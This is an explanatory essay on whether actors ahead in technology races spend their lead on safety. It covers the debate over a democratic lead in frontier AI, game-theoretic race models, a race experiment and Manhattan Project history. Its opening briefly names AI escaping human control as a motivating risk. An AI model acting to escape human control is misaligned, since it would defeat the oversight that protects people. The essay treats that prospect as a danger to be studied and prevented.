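# Do leaders in technology races slow down for safety? The record from the atomic bomb to frontier AI

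## The claim that a lead buys time for safety

Frontier labs are the few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, that compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Many people who work in them believe that upcoming systems could do enormous harm, by escaping human control or by helping someone build a weapon, and that preventing this takes time. A company that takes that time risks falling behind its rivals. Some AI companies and policy writers therefore argue that the United States and its allies should first get well ahead of China, then use part of that advantage to proceed carefully. This advantage is the democratic lead, meaning how far democracies are ahead of authoritarian states in AI.

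The proposal assumes that an actor who is ahead and has room to slow down for safety will do so. States and companies have held such leads before in nuclear weapons, missiles, spaceflight, airliners and medicines, and they left records of what they did.

### The argument and its main statements

The argument is that developers in a close race cut corners, that a large lead removes that pressure, and that a responsible leader then uses the extra time for safety. On this view, the democracies should build the lead first.

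Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He writes about superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, and the "intelligence explosion" he expects when AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. He argues that democracies with a healthy lead can "'cash in' parts of the lead, if necessary" and use the time for safety. His example is extra work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its makers intend. Earlier in the chapter, he describes this as either a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion or a shift of a large share of computing power from capability research to alignment research.

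If its rival keeps the same pace, a country two years ahead can pause for six months and still lead by eighteen months, but a country two months ahead would fall four months behind. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety" and expects a country with that lead to race through the intelligence explosion without stopping.

Two years later, Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models, published its own version of the argument. In *2028* (2026), it told American policymakers that they could "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" by 2028. To do so, they would have to enforce export controls on advanced chips more tightly and stop Chinese labs from using the outputs of American models to copy their abilities. Anthropic warned that in a neck-and-neck race, firms in both countries would feel pressure to release models faster,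 "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures", and governments might hold back from regulating for fear of falling behind.

That warning supports the first step of the argument. Anthropic is much less definite about what a leader would do with its one or two years. In its favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". Democracies have time to set rules and norms, American AI spreads through the world economy, and Washington gains leverage to bring Beijing into talks on AI governance. The company's three policy requests concern chips, copying and exports. A leader could take some care and still extend its lead, since a rival short of chips may slow down more than the leader does. But Anthropic neither describes nor promises a delay. It also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects an ongoing contest for advantage, which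 makes it harder to say when a leader could safely use its lead to slow down.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more explicit. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he wrote that democracies with a clear lead "may be able to 'spend' a portion of that lead" on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. He thought a lead of even one or two years could decide whether a working "MRI for AI" arrives before the most powerful systems do. In a footnote, however, he was "quite skeptical that any slowdown to address risk is possible", even among companies in democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. He added that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible".

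The same tension appears in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei describes export controls there as a way to give democracies a "buffer" they can use to build more carefully, and calls the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking for pacing, a limit on how fast capability advances so that safety work can keep up.

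The argument depends most on the assumption that a leader with slack will use it, but gives that assumption the least support. "If necessary" and "may be able to" describe what a leader could do. A lead may well be necessary for slowing down but not sufficient, for two reasons that follow from the argument itself.

A country with a lead may not use it for safety, for two reasons. The first is that the lead may seem too valuable to give up. Aschenbrenner wants it partly because he expects a two-year lead to mean complete military dominance, and he finds it plausible that even a few months could be decisive. If he is right, six months is a very large advantage to give up, and the officials who must decide will know it. The second is that a lead over China does not protect an American company from domestic competitors. If the company waits half a year, the country may stay comfortably ahead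 while the company loses customers to an American rival. Amodei's answer is a common legal framework for companies inside democracies, so the lead makes time for safety only if somebody also restrains the domestic race.

### Reasons to doubt it

Some critics of this claim expect the leader to press on. Dave Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money", and he thinks a handful of unregulated companies racing for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes. A company that pulls ahead still has the same incentive. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* objects to the language of national survival. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who held that twentieth-century states failed to remove existential threats because they put defending the nation ahead of protecting humanity. On this view, talking about a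 race makes the dangerous race more likely. It is also hard to see how a government would give up part of its lead after telling its public for years that everything depends on it.

Others doubt that anyone can measure the lead well enough to decide whether it leaves time to slow down. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks whether the lead is in benchmark scores, cyber offence, robotics, factories or the number of people who use the systems. One country could be ahead on some of these and behind on others, and a lead in the best model may last only a month. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) puts the American lead at a few months in research and several years in computing power, and concludes from the larger figure that the US has room to slow down. He adds that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or the methods behind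 them. A leader that misjudges its lead could therefore slow down when it has no time to spare, or rush when it has years.

The time a lead provides also depends on how the rival responds. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to Beijing, which may then act against Taiwan, or against the American AI effort itself, while it still can. In that case, a bigger lead would provide less undisturbed time than its size suggests.

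The most radical objection is that the leader's identity makes no difference. The companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers no to the question "Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?" It argues that present methods do not produce systems that do what their operators intend, that nobody understands the systems' internals well enough to write a safety manual, and that an AI does not simply take on the preferences of whoever is closest to it.

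Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks safety is achievable but needs many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause now and seek a deal with China. If that failed, he would go on "as slowly as possible without losing to China", which amounts to using whatever lead exists to slow down. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful, because a country that cheated could too easily race ahead and win.

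Much of this disagreement depends on how long the safety work takes. A two-year lead is long enough if the work takes six months, but every lead anyone has proposed is far too short if it takes ten years. The history of other technologies can show whether leaders slow down and how well they judge their own position, but it can't show how long this work will take.

### Terms

The word "slowdown" covers several different events. One imaginary maker of aircraft engines can illustrate them all.

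| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | How far an actor is ahead of its nearest rival, in time or in capability | The company has an engine ready ten months before anyone else. |
| Margin | The part of a lead that its holder could give up and still be ahead | It could wait nine months and still sell first. |
| Spending the margin | Accepting a delay, a restriction or a cost for the sake of safety while ahead, at the expense of the lead | It takes four months to look for cracks in the blades, and its lead falls to six. |
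| Pressing the advantage | Using a lead to get further ahead, to deploy sooner or to gain power or revenue | It sells the engine at once and puts the profit into the next one. |
| Coasting | Slowing down while ahead for reasons other than safety, such as cost or lost interest | Orders are good, so the board cuts the research budget. |
| Forced pause | A halt that an accident, a regulator or a rule fixed in advance imposes, and that the leader does not choose at the time | A blade breaks in flight and the aviation authority grounds the fleet. |

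Real events can fit more than one of these categories. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. How much of that delay was restraint depends on who or what stopped the work. A rule that a company wrote for itself is also hard to classify. Obeying it may be a forced pause, but writing it, or leaving it unchanged when it begins to hurt the company, may be a real choice.

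### Six questions for every case

1. Was the actor ahead? A laggard that slows down has no lead to spend.
2. Did it know? A leader that believes it is behind will behave like a laggard.
3. Did it give up time, capability or money? A pledge costs nothing until something has to wait.
4. Was safety the reason? Budgets, politics and boredom also slow programmes down.
5. Was it free to refuse? Obeying an order says little about what the leader would have done without one.
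6. What became of the lead? It may have shrunk or vanished. It may also have survived intact, if the extra care prevented a costly failure.

Suppose a company called Larkfield makes the world's best surgical robot. It announces that its next model will arrive six months late because it wants more time for safety tests. Larkfield seems to be using its lead to make its product safer.

Suppose the company's files become public. They might show that a competitor had already demonstrated a better machine to hospitals, so Larkfield was not ahead. They might show that a supplier could not deliver the motors before autumn, so Larkfield ran the tests while it had to wait anyway. Perhaps the regulator had said in private that it would refuse a licence, or the sales department wanted to clear the old stock. In each case, the six-month delay and the press release would have been the same. Larkfield used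 its lead for safety only if it was ahead and knew it, had a machine it could have sold, was under no order to wait, and held back because of the danger to patients.

A company that releases a product on schedule may still have sacrificed a lot for safety, by leaving out a feature or moving its best engineers to testing. Comparing the planned and actual release dates would not reveal this.

### Limits of the evidence

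Few races have a clear leader, a serious danger and public records, and those that do are not independent of each other. The races for the bomb, the missile and the moon landing all involved the same two governments, often in the same decade. Similar outcomes in these three races are therefore weaker evidence than similar outcomes in three unrelated industries would be.

People also choose the cases by hand. The research group AI Impacts collects examples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for actors who could have expected substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect them. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* the group draws lessons from three studies by Jeffrey Heninger, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.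 These cases can help explain how restraint comes about, but they cannot show how often leaders restrain themselves, because the project only includes cases of restraint or hesitation. Its definition also covers actors who were not leading a race, and it excludes a manufacturer that delays an airliner for fear that a crash would ruin the company. Accident reports have the opposite bias, because an inquiry usually begins after someone has pressed on and failed.

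The record probably undercounts small acts of caution, because quiet restraint leaves little evidence. If a government decides against a weapon, there is no test date to record, and the memo rejecting it may stay classified for decades. An engineer who persuades a team to wait two more weeks leaves at most an email. Still, missing records alone don't show that a leader was cautious.

Motives are the hardest part to establish, because the people who report them usually have something to gain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its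 decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower one. The company's paper on China raises the same problem because the policies it recommends would hobble the company's Chinese competitors; the ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, likened its policy writing to religious dogma. These interests don't make the claims false, but they do make minutes and letters from before the outcome better evidence than memoirs and press releases, and a sacrifice outsiders can check, such as a missed date or a refused sale, better evidence than a stated intention.

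## What models and experiments predict a leader will do

A leader's willingness to slow down depends on what it gains by staying ahead and on how its rival responds. Economists have modelled both since around 1980. Their first models concerned companies racing for a patent, where the worst outcome is wasted money. Later models, most of them written with AI in mind, add the risk of a disaster that harms everyone in the race.

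### Patent races

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, published by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues in 1983, presents an early model of two firms working toward the same discovery. Each firm's chance of success rises with the time it has already put in, and the patent is worth too little for both firms to keep going until one succeeds. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out at once. The earlier firm will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and after that it won't quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the later one knows it can only lose money by staying.

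A follower stays in the race only if it has some chance of overtaking the leader. It may have that chance if the research has several stages, because a lucky breakthrough in an early stage can put it in front. It may also have a chance if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because the follower can then catch up before the leader reacts. In such races, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, but once one firm is far enough ahead, the others drop out.

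Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) made progress depend partly on luck. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached the same two results for a two-stage race. The follower gets discouraged because it has further to go for the same prize.

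These results depend on the 1987 models' assumption that a firm's past work within a stage does not improve its chance of finishing that stage. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, dropped this assumption and got nearly the opposite result. If a firm's past work improves its chances, it can cut its spending as its knowledge grows and still have a good chance of winning, so the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Early in the race, the follower may still work less if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the one before. This fits some real rivalries better. For example, when the chip maker Transmeta unveiled a low-power processor in 2000, Intel promised to match it by the middle of the next year.

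Laboratory tests have not settled whether leaders invest more than followers. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model with paid players and found that leaders invested more only when followers were far behind. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, used a different game, in which a firm that invests also learns from its rival's research. Their players invested most when tied, less when leading, and least when behind.

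None of these models includes any danger, so a leader in them can slow down only for reasons other than safety. In Doraszelski's model, a leader coasts because its earlier work still improves its chance of winning. A historian who saw only the leader's falling budget could mistake coasting for caution.

### Safety as lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

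Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful the runner-up will cut its own safety and overtake. The limit on the leader's safety follows in three steps:

1. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so overtaking is worth *s* − Δ.
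2. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
3. The runner-up stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to 0.05, which is worth 0.05 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.25 × (1 − 0.8), also 0.05, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety of 0.3, which is worth 0.3 to it, compared with 0.1 for staying behind. With a lead of 0.6 at the same enmity, the leader can choose a safety of 0.75, and the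 chance of disaster falls to 25%. Lower enmity also helps. At 0.4, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose a safety of 0.5.

This is the democratic-lead argument in its purest form, since the leader puts every addition to its lead into safety until it is perfectly safe. It gives up its whole margin to do this. In the first example, its score ends up equal to that of a runner-up with a safety of 0.05, so it barely wins.

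The leader uses its lead for safety because of the model's assumptions. The winner takes everything and gains nothing more by winning sooner or by a wider margin, so a lead is useful only for safety. The team with the higher score is certain to win and everyone knows the scores, so the leader can add precautions until it is only just ahead without risking defeat. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, so the leader gets the full benefit of its own. And because each team chooses once, the leader cannot use its lead to build a bigger one. The formula gives the most safety the leader can choose and still win. The model assumes that the leader wants that much, which is not true of a company that earns more for every month it has the best product.

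The model's most surprising result is that knowing about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity of 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 37.5% chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The chance is about 59% if both teams know both capabilities, because teams that find they are close cut corners. It is about 63% if each team knows only its own capability.

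Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think this depends on two extreme assumptions: that the slightest edge guarantees victory, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, victory is partly a matter of luck, so cutting corners improves a team's chances less. Open information is then often safer than secrecy, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard. When the losers' carelessness also adds to the risk, the race becomes more dangerous, because laggards take less care and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

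*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which the risk of disaster depends entirely on the least careful player. Anyone more careful than the rest lowers their own chance of winning without reducing the risk, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restraint, and the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can last. No player in the model starts ahead, but its logic implies that a leader's restraint does little good if a rival can cause the same disaster.

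### The frustrated laggard

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk falls steadily as the lead grows. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a lead can make a race more dangerous because of how it affects the state that is behind.

Two states learn about a technology through three levels of knowledge. In each period, they can wait or deploy what they have. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has a better chance of winning but also a higher risk of a disaster that harms both. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better. At the top level of knowledge the technology is completely safe, so a state that hasn't reached that level always has a reason to wait.

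A simplified example shows why a laggard might rush despite the risk of disaster. Suppose winning is worth 0, losing −0.8 and a disaster −1, so enmity is high. If the laggard waits, it will certainly lose. If it rushes deployment, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of disaster and a 60% chance of losing. Rushing is worth −0.1 − (0.6 × 0.8), or −0.58, which is better than −0.8, so the laggard rushes. If losing were worth −0.2 instead, rushing would be worth −0.22 and the laggard would wait. It would also wait, just barely, if losing were still worth −0.8 but rushing had only a 2% chance of winning and the same 10% chance of disaster, because rushing would then be worth −0.804.

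A laggard is therefore tempted to cut corners only when there is both enmity and a decent chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up. A runner who is slightly behind and can win only by cheating is tempted to cut across the grass.

If such a laggard catches up, the race can become safer, because the laggard now understands the technology better and can get the same performance at less risk. Catching up lowers the risk when enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology works fairly well, but raises it when enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopelessly behind. The leader may also hurry when it faces a desperate laggard, to finish before its rival causes a disaster.

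The size of the lead therefore matters to anyone who wants democracies to build one over China. A small lead over a bitter and capable rival may be worse than none, while a very large lead may be the safest position. To get from a small lead to a very large one, the leader has to pass through a dangerous middle range.

In the model, a leader may also use safety gains to launch earlier. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states hold back from deploying the most powerful version while each attempt carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Once the risk falls below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

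### Pacing when the rival can respond

In September 2026, after Amodei's call for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two firms interested only in profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Fudenberg had also worked on the 1983 patent-race model, but the new model removes the finish line. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

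There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, a rate at which disaster strikes, that rises or stays the same as that firm moves further above it. The hazard comes from existing capability, so it continues during a pause until the threshold rises to that firm's level. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. A bigger lead therefore increases a firm's profits, which it did not do in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

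The paper compares two patterns, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level at the threshold rise with it at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until its rival or the threshold reaches it. At each distance, the leader compares the value of racing forever with the value of letting the rival draw level and pacing together from then on. It may do best to stop at once, later or never.

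A leader that stops loses its whole lead because the rival catches up. In exchange, the rival will also hold back. The democratic-lead argument is more optimistic, holding that a leader can slow down and still be ahead afterwards.

Which pattern can last depends on the hazard. The simplest case is a constant hazard above the threshold. If two level firms both race, their profits grow at α − β, and if both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β). Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth, and both firms prefer it if the hazard is lower than that. If the rival races no matter what, a firm that slows to speed *g* gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress continues to hurt it. It will therefore slow down alone only if the hazard is higher still. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that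 would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing is stable and universal racing is not |

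In the middle range, a leader's choice can depend on how its rival will behave. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is at the threshold and slightly ahead, with an effective hazard of 0.9. If its rival will pace after catching up, the leader slows down and both stay safe for good. If its rival will race regardless, the leader races immediately, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it, only 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would get by slowing down until the rival catches up.

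Faster safety progress favours pacing, because a firm then gives up less speed by keeping to the threshold. With *g* at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also favours pacing. But if the leader is already far past the threshold, it races forever, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and the firms would still be in danger while they waited. A leader that delays restraint too long may therefore no longer benefit from it.

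Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm keeps each new model internal for a time *L* before releasing it. A firm that secretly goes at full speed then gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can notice. With a lag of six months and *g* at 0.5, that lead is three months of full-speed progress, and the rival cannot erase it by racing afterwards. If the hazard is in the middle range, firms therefore keep pacing only when the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, inside the firms could shorten the lag.

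Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but in this model it makes restraint possible. Teams in the older model choose only once, while firms here can watch and respond to each other. Information helps them hold back because the threat to resume racing deters a rival only if that rival expects to get caught.

How much one company can achieve alone also depends on how its rivals respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months if they race. A common rule that served their joint interest would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab follows the rule, the others slow down too, but by less, and most of the benefit is lost. The model's inputs come from a scenario, so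 the numbers are illustrative.

### An experiment with 338 players

All these models assume players who calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how 338 people recruited online played a simple race. Each played a company racing one rival to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units.

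The more often a winner had played Unsafe, the greater their chance of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

The two main predictions the researchers registered in advance both failed. Players in the 90% group did not choose Unsafe less often than those in the 60% group, and players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

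The clearest pattern in a further search of the data was imitation. When a player was level with a rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 80%. The evidence that position mattered was weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). When the analysis left out what players had done in the first round, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). The effect also disappeared among players who had just played Unsafe themselves.

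This is weak support for the idea that leaders become more careful because they are ahead. The result is barely statistically significant in one version of an unplanned analysis and not significant in another. The analysis also uses a single coefficient for leaders and followers, so it can't separate leaders who became careful from followers who became reckless. The paper's title emphasizes the followers. And a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disasters in the AI models hurt everyone. If the pattern is real, it fits a leader who has been careful so far, faces a careful rival and has a comfortable lead.

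### What to look for in real cases

The models' predictions differ mainly because their assumptions about the prize, the danger and the rival differ. Documents from a real race can often show which assumptions held.

| Source | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Doraszelski | Whether the leader cut its spending because earlier work was still paying off. Smaller budgets without any added testing suggest coasting. |
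| Armstrong and colleagues | What the leader could gain by finishing sooner or further ahead. The more revenue or military power it expected, the less of its margin it should have spent. |
| Polborn | Whether a less careful rival could have caused the same disaster anyway, and whether the leader used this as a reason to go on. |
| Stafford and colleagues | How close the laggard was and how much it feared losing. Rushed tests and accidents should be most common in a capable laggard, and the leader may have hurried in response. |
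| Fudenberg and Koh | Whether the leader expected its rival to stop after drawing level, and how soon each could detect the other's secret work. |
| Gan | Whether rivals slowed down when one competitor did, and by how much. |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Whether the leader stayed careful after its rival took a visible risk, and whether it had been careful from the start. |

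## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1942 to 1955

The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. German chemists had split the uranium atom in 1938, and many of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb were refugees from Europe who thought Germany might be ahead. The Manhattan Project, the secret programme that followed, took 0.4% of American national output in 1944.

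Germany was barely in the race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* recounts that Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the workers and materials. The article defends the American decision to hurry in 1942, when nobody in Washington knew of Hitler's decision. The Americans knew by the end of 1944 but kept hurrying.

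### After Germany dropped out

The Alsos mission was a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear research. In November 1944, it captured a physicist's papers in Strasbourg, and its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. According to the CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, that Japan lacked the resources to make one. The Soviet Union had only a small research programme, so the United States led by several years.

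Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, appears to be the only scientist who left because of this. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that he had worked there only to stop Germany from getting the bomb first. He began to have doubts in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this four decades later and did not claim to remember the exact words.

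Joseph Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers had accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the evidence was false, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His departure therefore couldn't start a discussion about whether to continue work on the bomb.

Rotblat gathered from other conversations that scientists most often stayed because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

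The Manhattan Project sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to save time than between the surrender and the use of the bomb in August. The first test, known as Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July.

By then, American leaders were already thinking about the next rival. On 31 May, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told a committee on postwar atomic policy that the country should "push ahead as fast as possible in production and research" to be sure of staying ahead, while trying to improve relations with Moscow. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb decision, quotes the minutes, which record general agreement.

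The war with Japan makes the episode weaker evidence about how those ahead in a technology race generally behave. Leaders who believed that the bomb would shorten the war expected thousands more people to die with each month of delay, and few leaders in peacetime face that prospect. Still, a new reason for speed replaced the old one almost at once, and those in charge never paused to consider whether to continue the project.

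### A safety check and a warning

The project's physicists did investigate one catastrophic danger. Early in 1942, Edward Teller began to study whether an atomic bomb could set off a much larger explosion by fusing light atoms, as the sun does. His first rough equations suggested that it might spread to light elements in the earth's crust, and the physicists also worried about the nitrogen in the air. According to Galison and Bernstein, better calculations had made a runaway reaction look unlikely by the time Oppenheimer gathered a group at Berkeley that summer.

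Fusion could spread through nitrogen only if the reactions heated the surrounding gas enough to ignite it. To do that, they would have to release energy faster than the hot gas lost it. The calculations showed that the gas would radiate energy away too quickly, so the reaction would die out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after Trinity. They still thought further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

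This check was valuable, and it took only a few physicists while everyone else went on working. It did not reduce the project's lead. Because the result was reassuring, it doesn't show whether the project's leaders would have stopped if the physicists had found a real risk.

Other scientists were more worried about an arms race. In June 1945, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory under the physicist James Franck advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The Franck Report argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, and that such an attack would destroy the trust needed for international control. It recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries.

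The committee also thought that if international control was impossible, the United States should delay even a demonstration, because other countries would work less hard on a bomb while they could only guess that it was possible. By this reasoning, holding back would protect the lead, whereas in the models of Armstrong and colleagues, extra care always uses up some of a leader's advantage.

The government's scientific advisers (Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) replied within days that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use of the bomb. That month, they also recommended research on fusion weapons, which they thought could be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs then being built.

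### The monopoly and the offer to give it up

For four years after the war, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it built surprisingly few at first. The American figures below are declassified government totals, and the Soviet ones are later estimates.

| End of year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
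| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

The American stockpile stayed small after the war mostly for practical reasons, rather than as a deliberate effort to avoid an arms race. The country was demobilising and did not hurry, because it thought it had plenty of time. Many scientists went back to their universities. The graphite in the plutonium reactors was swelling, so engineers shut one down and ran the others at reduced power. Technicians assembled each bomb by hand. President Harry Truman did not learn how few bombs there were until April 1947. Production rose quickly after tests in 1948 proved designs that needed less material.

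The slow progress of the hydrogen bomb, the fusion weapon that Teller wanted, is harder to explain. According to the Wilson Center, Oppenheimer's lobbying for ordinary atomic weapons limited funding for the hydrogen bomb until August 1949. Galison and Bernstein found that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence opposed the weapon on moral grounds in late 1945. But they also found that Fermi was again urging work on it by early 1947, and that Oppenheimer supported the official programme from then on, despite some doubts. If restraint played a part, it was neither steady nor official policy. There was also a technical obstacle, since nobody yet knew how to make such a bomb work.

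The official attempt at restraint was an offer to put atomic energy under international control. Oppenheimer did much to shape the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal. The report questioned whether inspectors could police national atomic programmes, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants. Any national plant of that kind would then break the rules, whatever its purpose, and other countries would have time to react before it produced a weapon.

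Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, and arrange controls later.

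In July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to study their effects on warships. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union later blocked the plan in the Security Council.

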